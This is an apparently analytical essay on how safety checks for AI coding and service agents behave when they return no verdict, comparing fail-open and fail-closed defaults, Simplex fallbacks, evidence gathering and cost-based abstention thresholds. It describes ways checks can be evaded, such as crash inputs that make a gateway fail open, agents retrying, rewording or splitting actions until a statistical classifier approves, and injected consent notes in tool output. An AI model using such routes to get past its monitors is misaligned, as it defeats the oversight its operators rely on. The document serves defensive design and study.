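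Cisco's DefenseClaw inspects the prompts and tool calls of coding agents through a local gateway. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes separate settings for two kinds of gateway failure, both of which let the prompt or tool call through by default as of May 2026. The first setting covers unusable replies, such as malformed data or a reply with no decision. The second covers a gateway that is unreachable or returns a server error. Cisco separates them because an unusable reply probably means somebody has misconfigured the system and should get a conspicuous warning, whereas a gateway restart shouldn't disable a developer's tools. It recommends allowing in both cases on laptops and build machines, blocking only after unusable replies on strict production systems, and blocking in both cases on regulated systems that can't miss an inspection.

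The middle recommendation has a problem because a server error counts as an unreachable gateway. If an input crashes the gateway's inspection code, the "strict" configuration lets it through, and an attacker who found such an input could use it repeatedly. Each connected agent also has an older DefenseClaw setting that defaults to "closed", but the scripts that enforce the policy ignore it. An operator who read or changed only that setting would be wrong about what happens in an outage.

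Two of Anthropic's own features usually let a request or action proceed when a check fails. Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks* describes a beta feature that sends an organisation's prompts to a security server of its choice before Claude processes them. By default, a request goes ahead uninspected if the server doesn't answer within five seconds. In Claude Code, if a policy hook's script crashes or times out, the action usually goes on to whatever other permission checks apply. Anthropic warns that a mistyped path is enough to stop a policy hook from ever running. A script that exits with code 1, the conventional Unix code for failure, normally doesn't block the action either; it has to exit with code 2. Since version 2.1.295, developers can make most such failures block the action by adding `onFailure: "block"`.

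Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier approves actions in place of the user, works the opposite way. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews the actions. If the server gives no verdict on an action, for instance because its check timed out or its reply was cut short, Claude Code denies the action "rather than run it unreviewed", as Anthropic puts it. If the server doesn't review the session at all, perhaps because a company's proxy strips out the request for review, Claude Code itself sends the action to a classifier. This review is presumably of similar quality, and if the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code doesn't approve the action automatically.

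In Claude Code, a verdict can also be missing because a hook rewrote the command after the server reviewed it. The server's verdict covers only the original command, so Claude Code can deny the rewritten one and let the agent resubmit it for review.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable reviewer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the action doesn't run if the review session fails, times out or returns an unreadable answer. Developers who build their own agents with OpenAI's tools don't get this reviewer automatically. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* tells them to build one and to "fail closed if review times out or becomes unavailable".

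| Check | Missing verdict | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Azure OpenAI content filter | Filter down or late | Allow |
| Cisco DefenseClaw | Unusable reply, or gateway unreachable | Allow |
| Claude Enterprise inference hooks | Customer's server unreachable or late | Allow |
| Claude Code policy hooks | Script fails or times out | Usually continue to the other permission checks |
| Claude Code auto mode | Server gives no verdict on the action | Deny |
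| Claude Code auto mode | Server doesn't review the session | Ask another classifier |
| Codex Auto-review | Review fails or times out | Deny |

Most of these defaults seem to follow from what the check replaced or was added to. Auto mode and Auto-review replace a person whose approval the action already needed, so an action without a verdict lacks approval. The checks that fail open were added to systems that already worked without them, so without a verdict the system carries on as before. open-appsec's *Setup Behavior Upon Failure* describes the same default in ordinary web security, where a firewall waits up to three seconds for a verdict and then lets the traffic pass. The difference between the two groups resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's contrast between listing what is permitted and listing what is forbidden.

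That may explain the defaults, but it doesn't justify them for a customer who installed the filter because the system was unacceptable without it. Add-ons also don't technically have to fail open. The *Fail Modes Guide* covers a plugin that sends an agent's messages to an outside scanning service and blocks by default when a scan fails.

### What an agent does after a denial

A denied agent has to do something next, and the sensible response depends on why the verdict is missing. Anthropic gives different instructions for different causes:

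- If the classifier is overloaded or unreachable, the agent should retry after a few seconds. If retries keep failing, it should do read-only work, which doesn't need the classifier, and come back to the action later.
- Sometimes a separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. Retrying can't help, since the same text will trigger the filter again. Claude Code tells the agent that nobody has judged the action unsafe and that it should carry on with other tasks.
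- If the conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier to read and automatic shortening fails, an interactive session asks the user about the action. In an unattended run the action doesn't go ahead, and the agent continues without it.

Before version 2.1.225, Claude Code gave the agent the same message whether the safety filter had intervened or the classifier had judged an action dangerous, so the agent could not tell when its action might be fine.

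A check can also end without a verdict because a person doesn't respond. When an agent in auto mode tries to delete something critical, such as the user's home directory, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, it denies the command and tells the agent what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it stops showing them and denies such commands immediately until the user sends a new message.

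If the server returns no verdict on ten of the agent's responses in a row, Claude Code stops the agent's turn. In an unattended run, this ends the whole run with an error.

Actual denials have a different limit. After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. Anthropic chose not to halt at the first denial because every false alarm would then end a long task, whereas a retry takes little extra work. The limit is meant to stop a compromised or overeager agent from repeatedly trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

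In the original design, an unattended run ended when it reached this limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent now keeps working. Denials therefore no longer end an unattended run, although ten responses in a row without a verdict can.

That seems like a real loss, because each new attempt gives an imperfect judge another chance to make a mistake. Take the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported for an early version of the classifier, and suppose an agent makes several independent attempts at something unsafe. The chance that at least one gets through is

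$$1 - 0.83^n$$

which is about 43% for three attempts and 84% for ten. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that recognises a deletion once will probably recognise it again, so these figures are likely too high. But a limit on attempts caps the risk, and without one the risk keeps growing. With a sound verifier, a limit would only save time.

Codex is stricter. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it aborts the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews. It also tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround and, after a timeout, that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that Codex finds an acceptable way forward after more than half of denials in OpenAI's internal use. Much of the practical case for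 failing closed depends on how often agents recover this way, because a denial causes little disruption if the agent can usually do the job by another route.

### When stopping is dangerous

Whether to block an AI system's action by default depends on the danger, as does the choice between two types of electric door lock. When the power goes out, a "fail-secure" lock stays locked to keep intruders out, while a "fail-safe" lock unlocks so that people can escape a fire.

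Suppose driving software proposes a lane change and its checker returns no verdict. Blocking the lane change means staying in the lane, which is usually fine. But if the checker goes down and the system blocks every command, nothing is steering a car at motorway speed. Braking to a halt in a live lane can also cause a crash.

Suppose software adjusts a drip that is keeping a patient's blood pressure up. It proposes a lower dose, and the checker can't decide. "Block" could mean rejecting the change, which leaves the pump running at its last rate, or stopping the pump, which may make the patient's blood pressure collapse. Even the last rate is only safe for a while, because the patient's condition changes and a dose that was right an hour ago may be too high now.

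Software agents run into a milder version of this. An agent that moves money between accounts may debit one account with its first call and credit the other with its second. If a verifier approves the first call but can't decide on the second, blocking the second ensures that no unapproved action runs. But the money is then missing from both accounts, and the customer is worse off than if the agent had never started.

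A supposedly safe default can also be wrong for the situation. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers at Exponent, whom Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a side impact, but it was dangerous here because the pedestrian was under the car.

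### Simplex

The Simplex architecture suits systems that can't just stop. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha observes that engineers can often verify a simple controller but not the complex one they would prefer to use. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler secondary one based on the older 747's control laws.

Simplex works like this:

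1. Engineers define the safe states, such as the speeds and angles at which an aircraft can fly without breaking up or stalling.
2. They work out the recoverable region: a set of safe states within which the simple controller can keep the system indefinitely. Some safe states lie outside it, because a car one metre from a wall hasn't crashed yet but may have no way to avoid crashing.
3. The complex controller proposes a command. Before the command runs, a monitor works out every state the system could reach before the next check.
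4. If all of those states are in the recoverable region, the command runs. If they aren't, or if the monitor can't tell in time, the simple controller takes over.
5. The complex controller can resume once the system is comfortably inside the region again.

The safety argument is by induction. The system starts in the recoverable region. At each check, either the monitor has verified that the complex controller's command will keep the system there, or the simple controller takes over and keeps it there. The system therefore never leaves the region, whatever the complex controller commands.

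When linear equations describe a system well, engineers can compute a recoverable region. They choose a matrix $P$ so that the quantity $V(x) = x^\top P x$, where $x$ is the state, is positive except at the target state and always falls while the simple controller is running. If all the states with $V(x) \le c$ are safe, they form a recoverable region, because the system could leave only if $V$ rose. Engineers choose $P$ and the limit $c$ to make this region as large as they can, so that the complex controller can operate in more states.

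A car approaching an obstacle shows why the monitor has to act early. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. The monitor checks every half second, and between checks the complex controller could accelerate the car at up to 2 metres per second squared. At that rate, the car would cover 10.25 metres before the next check, reach 21 metres per second and need another 44.1 metres to stop. So the monitor has to brake if the obstacle is closer than about 54.4 metres. At 54 metres the car could still stop with 14 metres to spare, but if the monitor waited for its next check, the car could hit the obstacle.

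For Simplex to work, engineers have to establish several things:

- The simple controller keeps the system in the recoverable region from every state in it, despite disturbances such as wind.
- The monitor's prediction covers the worst command the complex controller could give, including delays in sensing and switching.
- The sensors and the model of the physics are accurate to within a known margin. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 67 metres, and braking at 54 is too late.
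- A fault in the complex controller can't stop the monitor or the simple controller from running, for instance by using up all the computer's memory.

Switching to a safe baseline suits learned systems because it doesn't require proving anything about the complex controller. The hard part is showing that a recoverable region exists and that the system can detect whether it is in that region. The Cruise crash was a sensing failure, since the fallback manoeuvre relied on a wrong account of what had happened.

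Software agents rarely have a model of their environment as good as a physical model of a car. For them, the nearest equivalent of a recoverable state is one from which a tested procedure can undo everything the agent has done so far. Databases do this for transactions. If the second half of a transfer can't go ahead, the database reverses the first half. POLAR, the system that searches for a way to reverse an agent's action, extends the idea to other tools. Some actions can't be reversed, such as leaking a password or sending a message that the recipient then reads, so the check on them has to finish before they run. If waiting does no harm, holding the action is an adequate baseline.

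### The case for failing open

The simplest argument for failing open is availability, because a check that fails closed can take down everything behind it. If a Claude Enterprise customer chooses "Block the request" and its security server keeps failing, Anthropic stops contacting the server and blocks every request it would have inspected. Anthropic waits ten minutes before testing whether the server has recovered, although an administrator can restore the check sooner. An attacker who can knock out the server can thus stop the whole organisation from using Claude. For a hospital or an emergency service, that could do more harm than letting a few prompts through uninspected.

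Low stakes are another reason to allow by default. If a check guards only against mildly rude replies, ten minutes without it does very little harm. But a coding agent's actions differ greatly in the harm they can do, so a single default will be wrong for some of them.

The best-supported argument is that people switch off checks that get in their way. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 62% of Claude Code users had either clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command or used the mode that skips almost all checks, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are very broad. By Anthropic's count, 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which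 can do almost anything a shell can.

Anthropic published these figures while announcing that auto mode would replace prompts by default, so it had a reason to make prompts look bad. But Trębacz and colleagues saw the same behaviour at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command that began with "python". One configuration file permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off. Even Claude Code's mode for skipping checks kept a prompt for deleting critical directories, but Anthropic has since added a variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, that turns off that prompt too.

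These figures give little support for failing open. The users were reacting to frequent prompts from a system that was working as intended, not to actions blocked during an outage, and failing open on missing verdicts wouldn't have removed those prompts. But the figures show that a default can't protect people who have turned off the check, and that many will turn it off if it interrupts them enough.

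In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, failing open lets 40 of the 100 unsafe actions run, and failing closed lets none run while the check is on. But if blocked work pushes a share $u$ of all activity into a mode with no checks, about $100u$ unsafe actions run there. Failing closed therefore lets fewer unsafe actions run unless roughly 40% or more of activity moves to that mode.

The threshold is much lower for rare outages. If the only missing verdicts come from a service that is down 1% of the time at random, failing open lets through about one in every hundred unsafe actions, and failing closed is worse if it moves more than 1% of activity to the unchecked mode. A short outage probably won't lead many people to switch off a check permanently, but only a few would have to do so for failing closed to be worse. This low threshold is the strongest argument for Cisco's decision to let DefenseClaw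 fail open when its gateway restarts on a developer's laptop.

The argument that users will bypass a check that fails closed is weak when the check exists to stop attackers. If an attacker can cause the missing verdicts, failing open can let all 100 unsafe actions run, and failing closed can't let through more than that even if every user switches the check off.

Organisations can also make the check harder to switch off. Anthropic lets administrators disable the mode that skips checks and ignore developers' own approval rules. This removes the easiest ways round the check, but frustrated developers may switch to a tool the administrator doesn't control. Blocking fewer safe actions is likely to work better, because it removes their reason to switch.

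If a company fails open, it can still review the undecided actions once the check is working again. This is reasonable for changes to files under version control, which a developer can reverse later. It requires a list of the unreviewed actions, which not every product keeps. Anthropic's inference hooks normally log each request that proceeds without inspection, but if repeated failures make Anthropic stop contacting the customer's server, the log records only that contact stopped. The page where administrators monitor the server also fails open, displaying zero failures if Anthropic can't read the failure counts.

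## Helping the verifier decide: more evidence, clarification and narrower actions

A default settles an undecided case without adding any information about it. Another option is to add a fact or alter the action and send the case back to the same verifier. If a sound verifier then approves it, the approval is as trustworthy as any other it gives, so coverage rises without weakening the guarantee.

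This works only if the new fact is true and the action that runs is exactly the one the verifier approved.

### Matching the response to the gap

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian sort an agent's reasons for pausing by what is missing, and give each gap its own recovery step.

| Gap | Example | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification: the call lacks a required field | "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", at a company with two Sarahs | Ask the user for that field |
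| Verification: the agent can't confirm the current state | Whether a server came back up after a restart | Run one limited check, then continue or hand over to a person |
| Authority: nobody has approved this exact step | Paying Sarah Smith $5,000 | State what the action will change and ask for approval |

These checks run in a wrapper around the agent's tools. For the $500 bonus, the wrapper finds an amount but no unique employee and no reason for the payment, so it blocks the call and names the two missing fields. To confirm a server's state, it polls the server up to five more times at half-second intervals. This verification is "bounded" because the agent gets no new powers during the checks and the checks can't go on forever.

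Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tried the wrapper with seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and server administration. In 120 tasks something was missing, and in the other 24 the user had supplied it. The wrapper stopped the agent in 87.5% to 91% of the incomplete tasks, compared with 51% to 80% when the agents had no safety instructions. It let through 75% to 92% of the complete tasks. Putting the safety instructions in the prompt instead had erratic effects. GPT-4o went from finishing 19 of the 24 complete tasks to finishing one.

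These figures measure whether an agent stops at the right moment, not whether the question or lookup that follows leads to the right action. The check for approval was also a language model, so the wrapper isn't sound on authority gaps.

### Gathering a missing fact

The easiest evidence to add is a fact already in a record the company trusts, such as whether a flight has departed. The system looks it up, adds it to the case and runs the verifier again.

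It matters who supplies the fact. A sound rule that requires the customer's consent can still approve actions the customer never agreed to if the verifier takes the agent's word for it. In LEANGUARD, the guard that Sankar and colleagues built, a component outside the model reads the company's database and the log of earlier events before each decision. Text inside a tool's output never counts as evidence, so an attacker can't get a payment approved by planting a note there that says the customer has agreed.

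Facts from the open web are less trustworthy, but they can still help a check that is only statistical to begin with. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, describe a language-model judge that decides whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct. It works in stages:

1. The judge gives a verdict from its own knowledge. The system measures its uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false", and accepts the verdict if the uncertainty is below a threshold.
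2. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. It accepts this verdict if the uncertainty is below a second threshold.
3. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains and the case is left for a person.

The system sets both thresholds together, on questions with known answers, so that the share of wrong verdicts among all those it accepts stays below a chosen target. With a target of 20%, search raised coverage by a lot. These examples all concern answers written by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model:

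| Question set | Judge | Coverage without search | Coverage with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B | 87% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 85% |
| NQ-Open | Qwen3-8B | 7% | 82% |
| PopQA | Qwen3-4B | 4% | 100% |

A 20% target allows one in five accepted verdicts to be wrong, which is far too many for approving payments. At a 5% target, coverage was usually close to zero and never exceeded 21% for any judge on any question set, even with search. The judges were small models, so a current frontier model would presumably do better. The error rates also depend on another language model, which judged whether each answer matched the reference.

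In 14% to 29% of cases, the search results made the judge less certain, so the second verdict needs its own threshold. When Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches on two question sets about three months later, most of the pages had changed, but the error rate stayed below the target. The tests didn't include pages written to mislead the judge, which someone might publish to get an agent's action approved.

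### Asking the user

Users are the best source for what they want, but not always for the facts. A customer can say which of two bookings she meant to cancel, but the verifier should check the airline's records to see whether the flight has left, particularly if a refund depends on it.

When the system asks the user a question, it should ask only for what the verifier lacks and say what the agent will do with the answer. It then has to turn the reply into evidence without reading more into it than the user said. LEANGUARD ties each confirmation to one exact action, its arguments and the state of the records at the time, and lets the agent use it once. So a customer's agreement to a $50 refund doesn't authorise a $500 refund or a second $50 refund.

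The weak point is interpreting ordinary conversation, because LEANGUARD's proofs start from a consent record and don't cover how the system produces one. In the experiments, a separate language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and an audit found some mistakes, including an approval that omitted the customer's limit on what she would pay. A real screen with the amount and a button would avoid this. Hong and colleagues count user confirmation as an exact check on the same basis, since fixed code requires it and the agent can't skip it.

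It also helps to tell the agent what is missing. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare denial with one that named the rule the call had broken and gave a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The agent later corrected 9.1% of the actions denied with a hint, compared with 5.5% of those denied without one. The share is still low, partly because many denied actions should never run. Of the 1,613 denials across both conditions, 344 concerned actions that the agent had already completed or that the policy ruled out. In another 483, the right response was a lookup or a question, because 298 needed an earlier step, such as confirming the customer's identity, and 185 needed the customer's approval.

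### Splitting a task into checkable parts

If a request is too complex to check in time, the system can divide it and check the pieces. The guarantee still holds if the safety property applies to each piece separately. For example, if emails must not contain passwords, the system can check 100 emails one at a time.

Splitting an action into smaller ones fails when the property being checked concerns a total or a sequence. Suppose an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100, and an agent wants to spend another 70. The verifier refuses, so the agent splits the purchase into 40 and 30. If the verifier compares each purchase with the 40 units that remained at the start, it approves both, and the account ends up 30 over budget. Updating the balance after the first purchase would make it refuse the second. LEANGUARD counts an amount when it dispatches the call, before the outcome is known,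 so two purchases in quick succession can't both use the same remaining budget.

The size of the pieces also affects how well a fallible judge performs. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) varied how many planned actions a language model reviews in one call. They took correct plans and made a flawed copy of each by replacing the last action with a wrong one, such as exchanging an order for an item the customer hadn't requested. The judge then reviewed a "window" of the last one, two, three, five or eight actions. Longer windows contained more planned actions but no more information, because none of the actions had run yet and the judge had no results to review.

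Han and colleagues scored the judge by subtracting the share of correct plans it rejected from the share of flawed plans it rejected:

$$J = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{flawed}) - P(\text{reject} \mid \text{correct})$$

A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that rejects everything catches every error but scores 0, the same as one that accepts everything or flips a coin.

In the main test, where the judge had to accept or reject, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.602 on retail tasks with two actions and 0.035 with eight. At eight, it rejected 29 of the 31 correct plans. Perhaps it was only being forced to choose when it would rather have said "I can't tell", so Han and colleagues also ran a version with a third answer, "defer". They calculated J from only the plans that the judge decided:

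| Planned actions per review | Correct plans deferred | J on decided plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0.579 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.623 |
| 3 | 32% | 0.608 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.307 |
| 8 | 61% | 0.177 |

Letting the judge abstain didn't make the long reviews reliable. With eight actions to review, it deferred on 19 of the 31 correct plans and wrongly rejected 9 of the other 12.

The missing results seem to cause most of the problem. In 93 of the 95 deferrals at length eight, the judge's stated reason was that it needed an observation. When Han and colleagues supplied the results that the earlier actions would have produced, the accept-or-reject score at that length rose from 0.035 to 0.490. Adding a similar amount of meaningless text had no effect. Extra unexecuted steps hurt the judge's performance, but the right facts improved it a lot, so the study isn't evidence against gathering facts.

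It is less clear how far the retail result generalises. On AppWorld, whose tasks span several apps, J on decided plans was 0.419 at two actions and 0.487 at eight, which is not a significant difference. The retail figures also rest on 31 correct plans, all taken from the benchmark's solutions. When the same judge reviewed correct eight-action plans drafted by an agent, it rejected 28% of them, compared with 94% of the benchmark's. But the weakness also appears in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.953 with one action and 0 with eight in the accept-or-reject test on retail tasks.

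A team can't supply the results of actions that haven't run, and having a model predict them repaired almost none of the damage at length eight. But the team can let the agent do its lookups first, since reading a record usually changes nothing, and then have the judge use those results to review each change. Linked steps, such as the two halves of a transfer, still have to be grouped so that either all of them run or none do.

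### Choosing a narrower action

Sometimes the verifier can't approve the proposed action but could approve a more limited one that achieves most of the same goal. Of the 5,792 calls that LEANGUARD stopped on DTap because it couldn't model their effects, nearly half were shell commands. An agent that needs to read a log file could use a file-reading tool instead of a shell command, which would make the effect much easier to check. Another 835 of the stopped calls were orders to buy or sell shares that didn't state a price, so LEANGUARD couldn't work out their cost.

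Sankar and colleagues also automated the search for an acceptable alternative. Given a denied call $x$, the program goes through a short list of edited calls $C$ and looks for an $x'$ such that

$$\mathrm{EditOK}(x, x') \ \text{ and } \ D(x') = \text{allow}$$

$D$ is the guard's ordinary decision. EditOK is a separate condition, written in advance, that specifies which edits preserve what the user wanted. In the budget example, the program could cut the purchase from 70 units to 40 only if the task allows a smaller purchase. The program returns an edit only with a machine-checked proof that the policy allows it. The guard checks the edited call again before it runs, in case the records have changed.

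They tested this on LEANGUARD's denials on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Most of these denials were refusals under a rule rather than missing verdicts, but the method would work the same way for either. An argument with the wrong value had caused 252 of the denials, and the program found a provably allowed edit for 88 of them, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases it redirected a refund to the original payment method, and in 18 it switched the payment for a flight change from a travel certificate to a card.

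An allowed action may not be what the customer wants. A customer who asked for store credit, for example, may not want the money back on her card, so the agent should tell her about the change before making it. The agents also never received the edits, because Sankar and colleagues ran the search after the conversations had ended. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same edited call on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with only 7 of the other 66. This is consistent with the edits being useful, but agents that found the fix themselves may have been doing better in general.

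How much of an agent's work can stay within checkable rules depends on the job. Hong and colleagues' figure of 74% means that 93 of 126 requirements were enforceable. The share was 82% for τ²-bench (42 of 51), 94% for a car's voice assistant (17 of 18), and 60% for a medical-records assistant (34 of 57). Language models wrote the medical requirements, because that benchmark had none. The other two policies came with their benchmarks, and their combined share is 86%. Of all the enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple checks, such as comparing an argument with a database record.

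Enforcing these rules in code also maintained or improved task completion, perhaps because a blocked agent gets clear feedback and tries something better. When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks.

These numbers are encouraging, but they come from agents with a fixed job and a short list of tools. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, only 7 had rules precise enough to verify, and only one of those was for a general-purpose agent. The share of checkable requirements is probably far lower for an agent that can browse any website and run any program. Even if most requirements are checkable, most actions may not be, because one uncheckable requirement could apply to most of what an agent does.

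Narrowing an agent's actions too far can block legitimate work. In the DTap tests, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change them. Attacks written directly into the agent's instructions succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success on legitimate tasks stayed at 75% in telecoms, where they rarely required changing anything, but fell to zero in travel and finance.

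### Retries

Suppose a solver runs out of time and the system runs it again with a longer limit. If the solver is sound, every approval it gives is correct, no matter how many failed runs came before.

When a system retries a check, the facts must still be current, because a flight can depart between one run and the next. The system should retry the check, not the action. If an agent sends a payment and gets no reply, sending it again may pay the recipient twice, so LEANGUARD treats a payment with an unknown outcome as possibly complete and doesn't repeat it automatically.

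With a statistical check, the risk of a wrong approval grows with each try, as when an agent repeatedly tries to get past Claude Code's classifier. If the check wrongly approves a given unsafe action with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one wrong approval in $n$ tries is $1 - (1 - p)^n$. With $p$ at 1%, this is about 9.6% after ten tries and 63% after a hundred. If the check gives the same answer every time, the risk stays at 1%, but retrying doesn't help. Whether or not the tries are independent, the risk is at most $np$, or 10% for ten tries.

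A cap on the number of tries therefore restores a bound on the risk, though a looser one. Up to three tries at 1% each carry a total risk of at most 3%. To keep the total within 1%, the system has to make each try stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed risk by the number of tries, so ten tries get 0.1% each. If nobody knows in advance how many tries there will be, the first can have 0.5%, the next 0.25%, and so on, halving each time so that the sum never reaches 1%.

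The verifier decides fewer cases when each try must meet a stricter error target. In the NQ-Open example, lowering the target from 20% to 10% cut coverage from 82% to 2%. Several strict tries might therefore decide fewer cases than a single ordinary one, particularly if they tend to give the same answer.

Choosing thresholds is a form of repeated testing too. Badshah and colleagues used 1,000 calibration questions at a time, so their search could compare up to a million pairs of thresholds. Some pairs will look good by luck. Their proof covers a pair fixed in advance, so they also report a version with a Bonferroni correction for the search, which requires a lower observed error rate. For a pair that accepts 800 verdicts, an observed rate just under 18% can meet the 20% target without the correction, but correcting for a million pairs lowers the limit to about 13%.

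### Rewording a request until it passes

Retrying a sound solver is harmless only if its input stays the same. If a language model translates the request into logic, each new wording is another chance for the translation to omit the condition that made the action unsafe. If this happens independently with 1% of wordings, the chance that the solver approves at least one wrong translation in ten wordings is about 9.6%, even though the solver has made no mistake. A cap on retries must therefore apply to all attempts at the same goal. If it applies only to identical requests, an agent can get around it by changing a word.

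Rewording can also produce a correct verdict on a different question. The checker could not decide whether "you can enter" was valid for the park visitor with $35.40, because his entry depended on whether he had bought credits. "You can enter if you have bought enough credits" would be valid, and telling him this would be helpful. But if the gate opens whenever the checker returns VALID, it will open even if he hasn't bought any.

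The same thing can happen to the rules. τ²-bench requires that an airline's agent not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. No exact check can decide what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a checkable substitute that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". They describe it as weaker than the original rule. An agent could still make the forbidden offer by writing "type 'compensation' if you'd like a voucher", and the customer's reply would unlock the tools. The tools would also stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want something for this delay".

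If passing the new check guarantees that the original requirement holds, the system loses some coverage but keeps its guarantee. Hong and colleagues also give an example of this kind, in which an agent is supposed to collect a customer's details before asking about the trip. The developers could enforce that order by giving each stage to a separate sub-agent. If the new check can pass while the original requirement fails, the guarantee covers only the new wording.

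For a single request, the practical safeguard is to keep the user's original words and run only the exact version the verifier approved. If the two differ in a way that could matter to the user, the system should show her the difference and ask.

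## Setting an abstention threshold from costs

Some actions stay undecided even after the system has looked up the missing facts and asked the user. If the next check is a classifier or a language-model judge, it can usually estimate the probability that each action is unsafe, such as 3% for a deletion. Somebody then has to choose which probabilities are low enough to allow an action, which are high enough to block it, and which call for a reviewer.

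The calculations here assume that the probabilities are correct, for example, that 3% of the actions scored at 3% are unsafe. Trained models' scores are often less reliable, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the standard rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors.

### Allow, block or defer

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the cost-based form of the rule, in which the system abstains when the expected cost of its best verdict exceeds the cost of abstaining.

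For an agent's action, let $p$ be the probability that the action is unsafe. Three costs matter:

- $L$ is the harm if an unsafe action runs.
- $B$ is the cost of blocking a safe action, such as a delay or a lost sale.
- $c$ is the cost of a review. The reviewer here is perfect; with a fallible one, $c$ would also have to include the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes.

Allowing the action has an expected cost of $pL$, blocking it costs $(1-p)B$, and deferring costs $c$. Allowing is at least as cheap as deferring when $pL \le c$, and blocking is at least as cheap as deferring when $(1-p)B \le c$. So if review is worth using at all, the rule is:

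$$\text{allow if } p \le \frac{c}{L}, \qquad \text{block if } p \ge 1 - \frac{c}{B}, \qquad \text{defer in between}$$

With $L = 100$, $B = 2$ and $c = 1$, the system should allow an action when $p$ is at most 0.01, block it when $p$ is at least 0.5, and otherwise defer.

| Probability unsafe | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of deferring | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 1 | Allow |
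| 0.05 | 5 | 1.9 | 1 | Defer |
| 0.3 | 30 | 1.4 | 1 | Defer |
| 0.8 | 80 | 0.4 | 1 | Block |

An action with a 5% chance of being unsafe is very probably safe, but it still goes to the reviewer, because a wrong approval is 50 times as bad as a wrong block.

Review isn't always worth using. Without a reviewer, the system would allow an action if $pL$ were less than $(1-p)B$, so it would switch from allowing to blocking at $p = B/(L+B)$, or about 0.0196 here. At that point both choices cost the same:

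$$\frac{LB}{L+B} = \frac{200}{102} \approx 1.96$$

For any other $p$, either allowing or blocking is cheaper than this. A deferral band therefore exists only if $c$ is below $LB/(L+B)$. If a review cost 1.5 instead of 1, the band would shrink to between 0.015 and 0.25, and at 2.5 it would disappear. (The earlier limit of about 140, for approvals of which 0.7% are unsafe, comes from the same comparison between allowing and blocking.)

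The quantity $LB/(L+B)$ is smaller than $B$, however large $L$ is. So a review that costs more than blocking a safe action is never worth doing, even when the possible harm is catastrophic, because blocking prevents the same harm at a lower cost. This assumes that $B$ covers everything that can go wrong when the system blocks, which it might not when the system controls a medical drip or a moving car, because stopping either one can itself cause harm.

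### What the thresholds do to the guarantee

In the running example, a sound verifier leaves 1,000 actions undecided, of which 40 are unsafe. Suppose a second check gives 800 of them a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, 160 a 10% chance and 40 a 50% chance. The expected numbers of unsafe actions in the three groups are then 4, 16 and 20, which add up to the correct total of 40.

| Policy for the 1,000 actions | Total cost | Unsafe actions that run |
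| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow all | 4,000 | 40 |
| Block all | 1,920 | 0 |
| Defer all | 1,000 | 0 |
| Use the two thresholds | 600 | 4 |

The thresholds give the lowest cost, but four unsafe actions run. Once the company allows any action with a nonzero probability of being unsafe, it can't guarantee that no unsafe action will run. It still has a statistical guarantee: each allowed action has at most a $c/L$ chance of being unsafe, so on average no more than 1% of allowed actions are unsafe. Reviewing the other 800 actions would stop all four unsafe ones, at a cost of 200 for each one stopped, which is twice the harm it would do. A company that has promised "no unsafe action runs" has to either review those 800 actions or block them.

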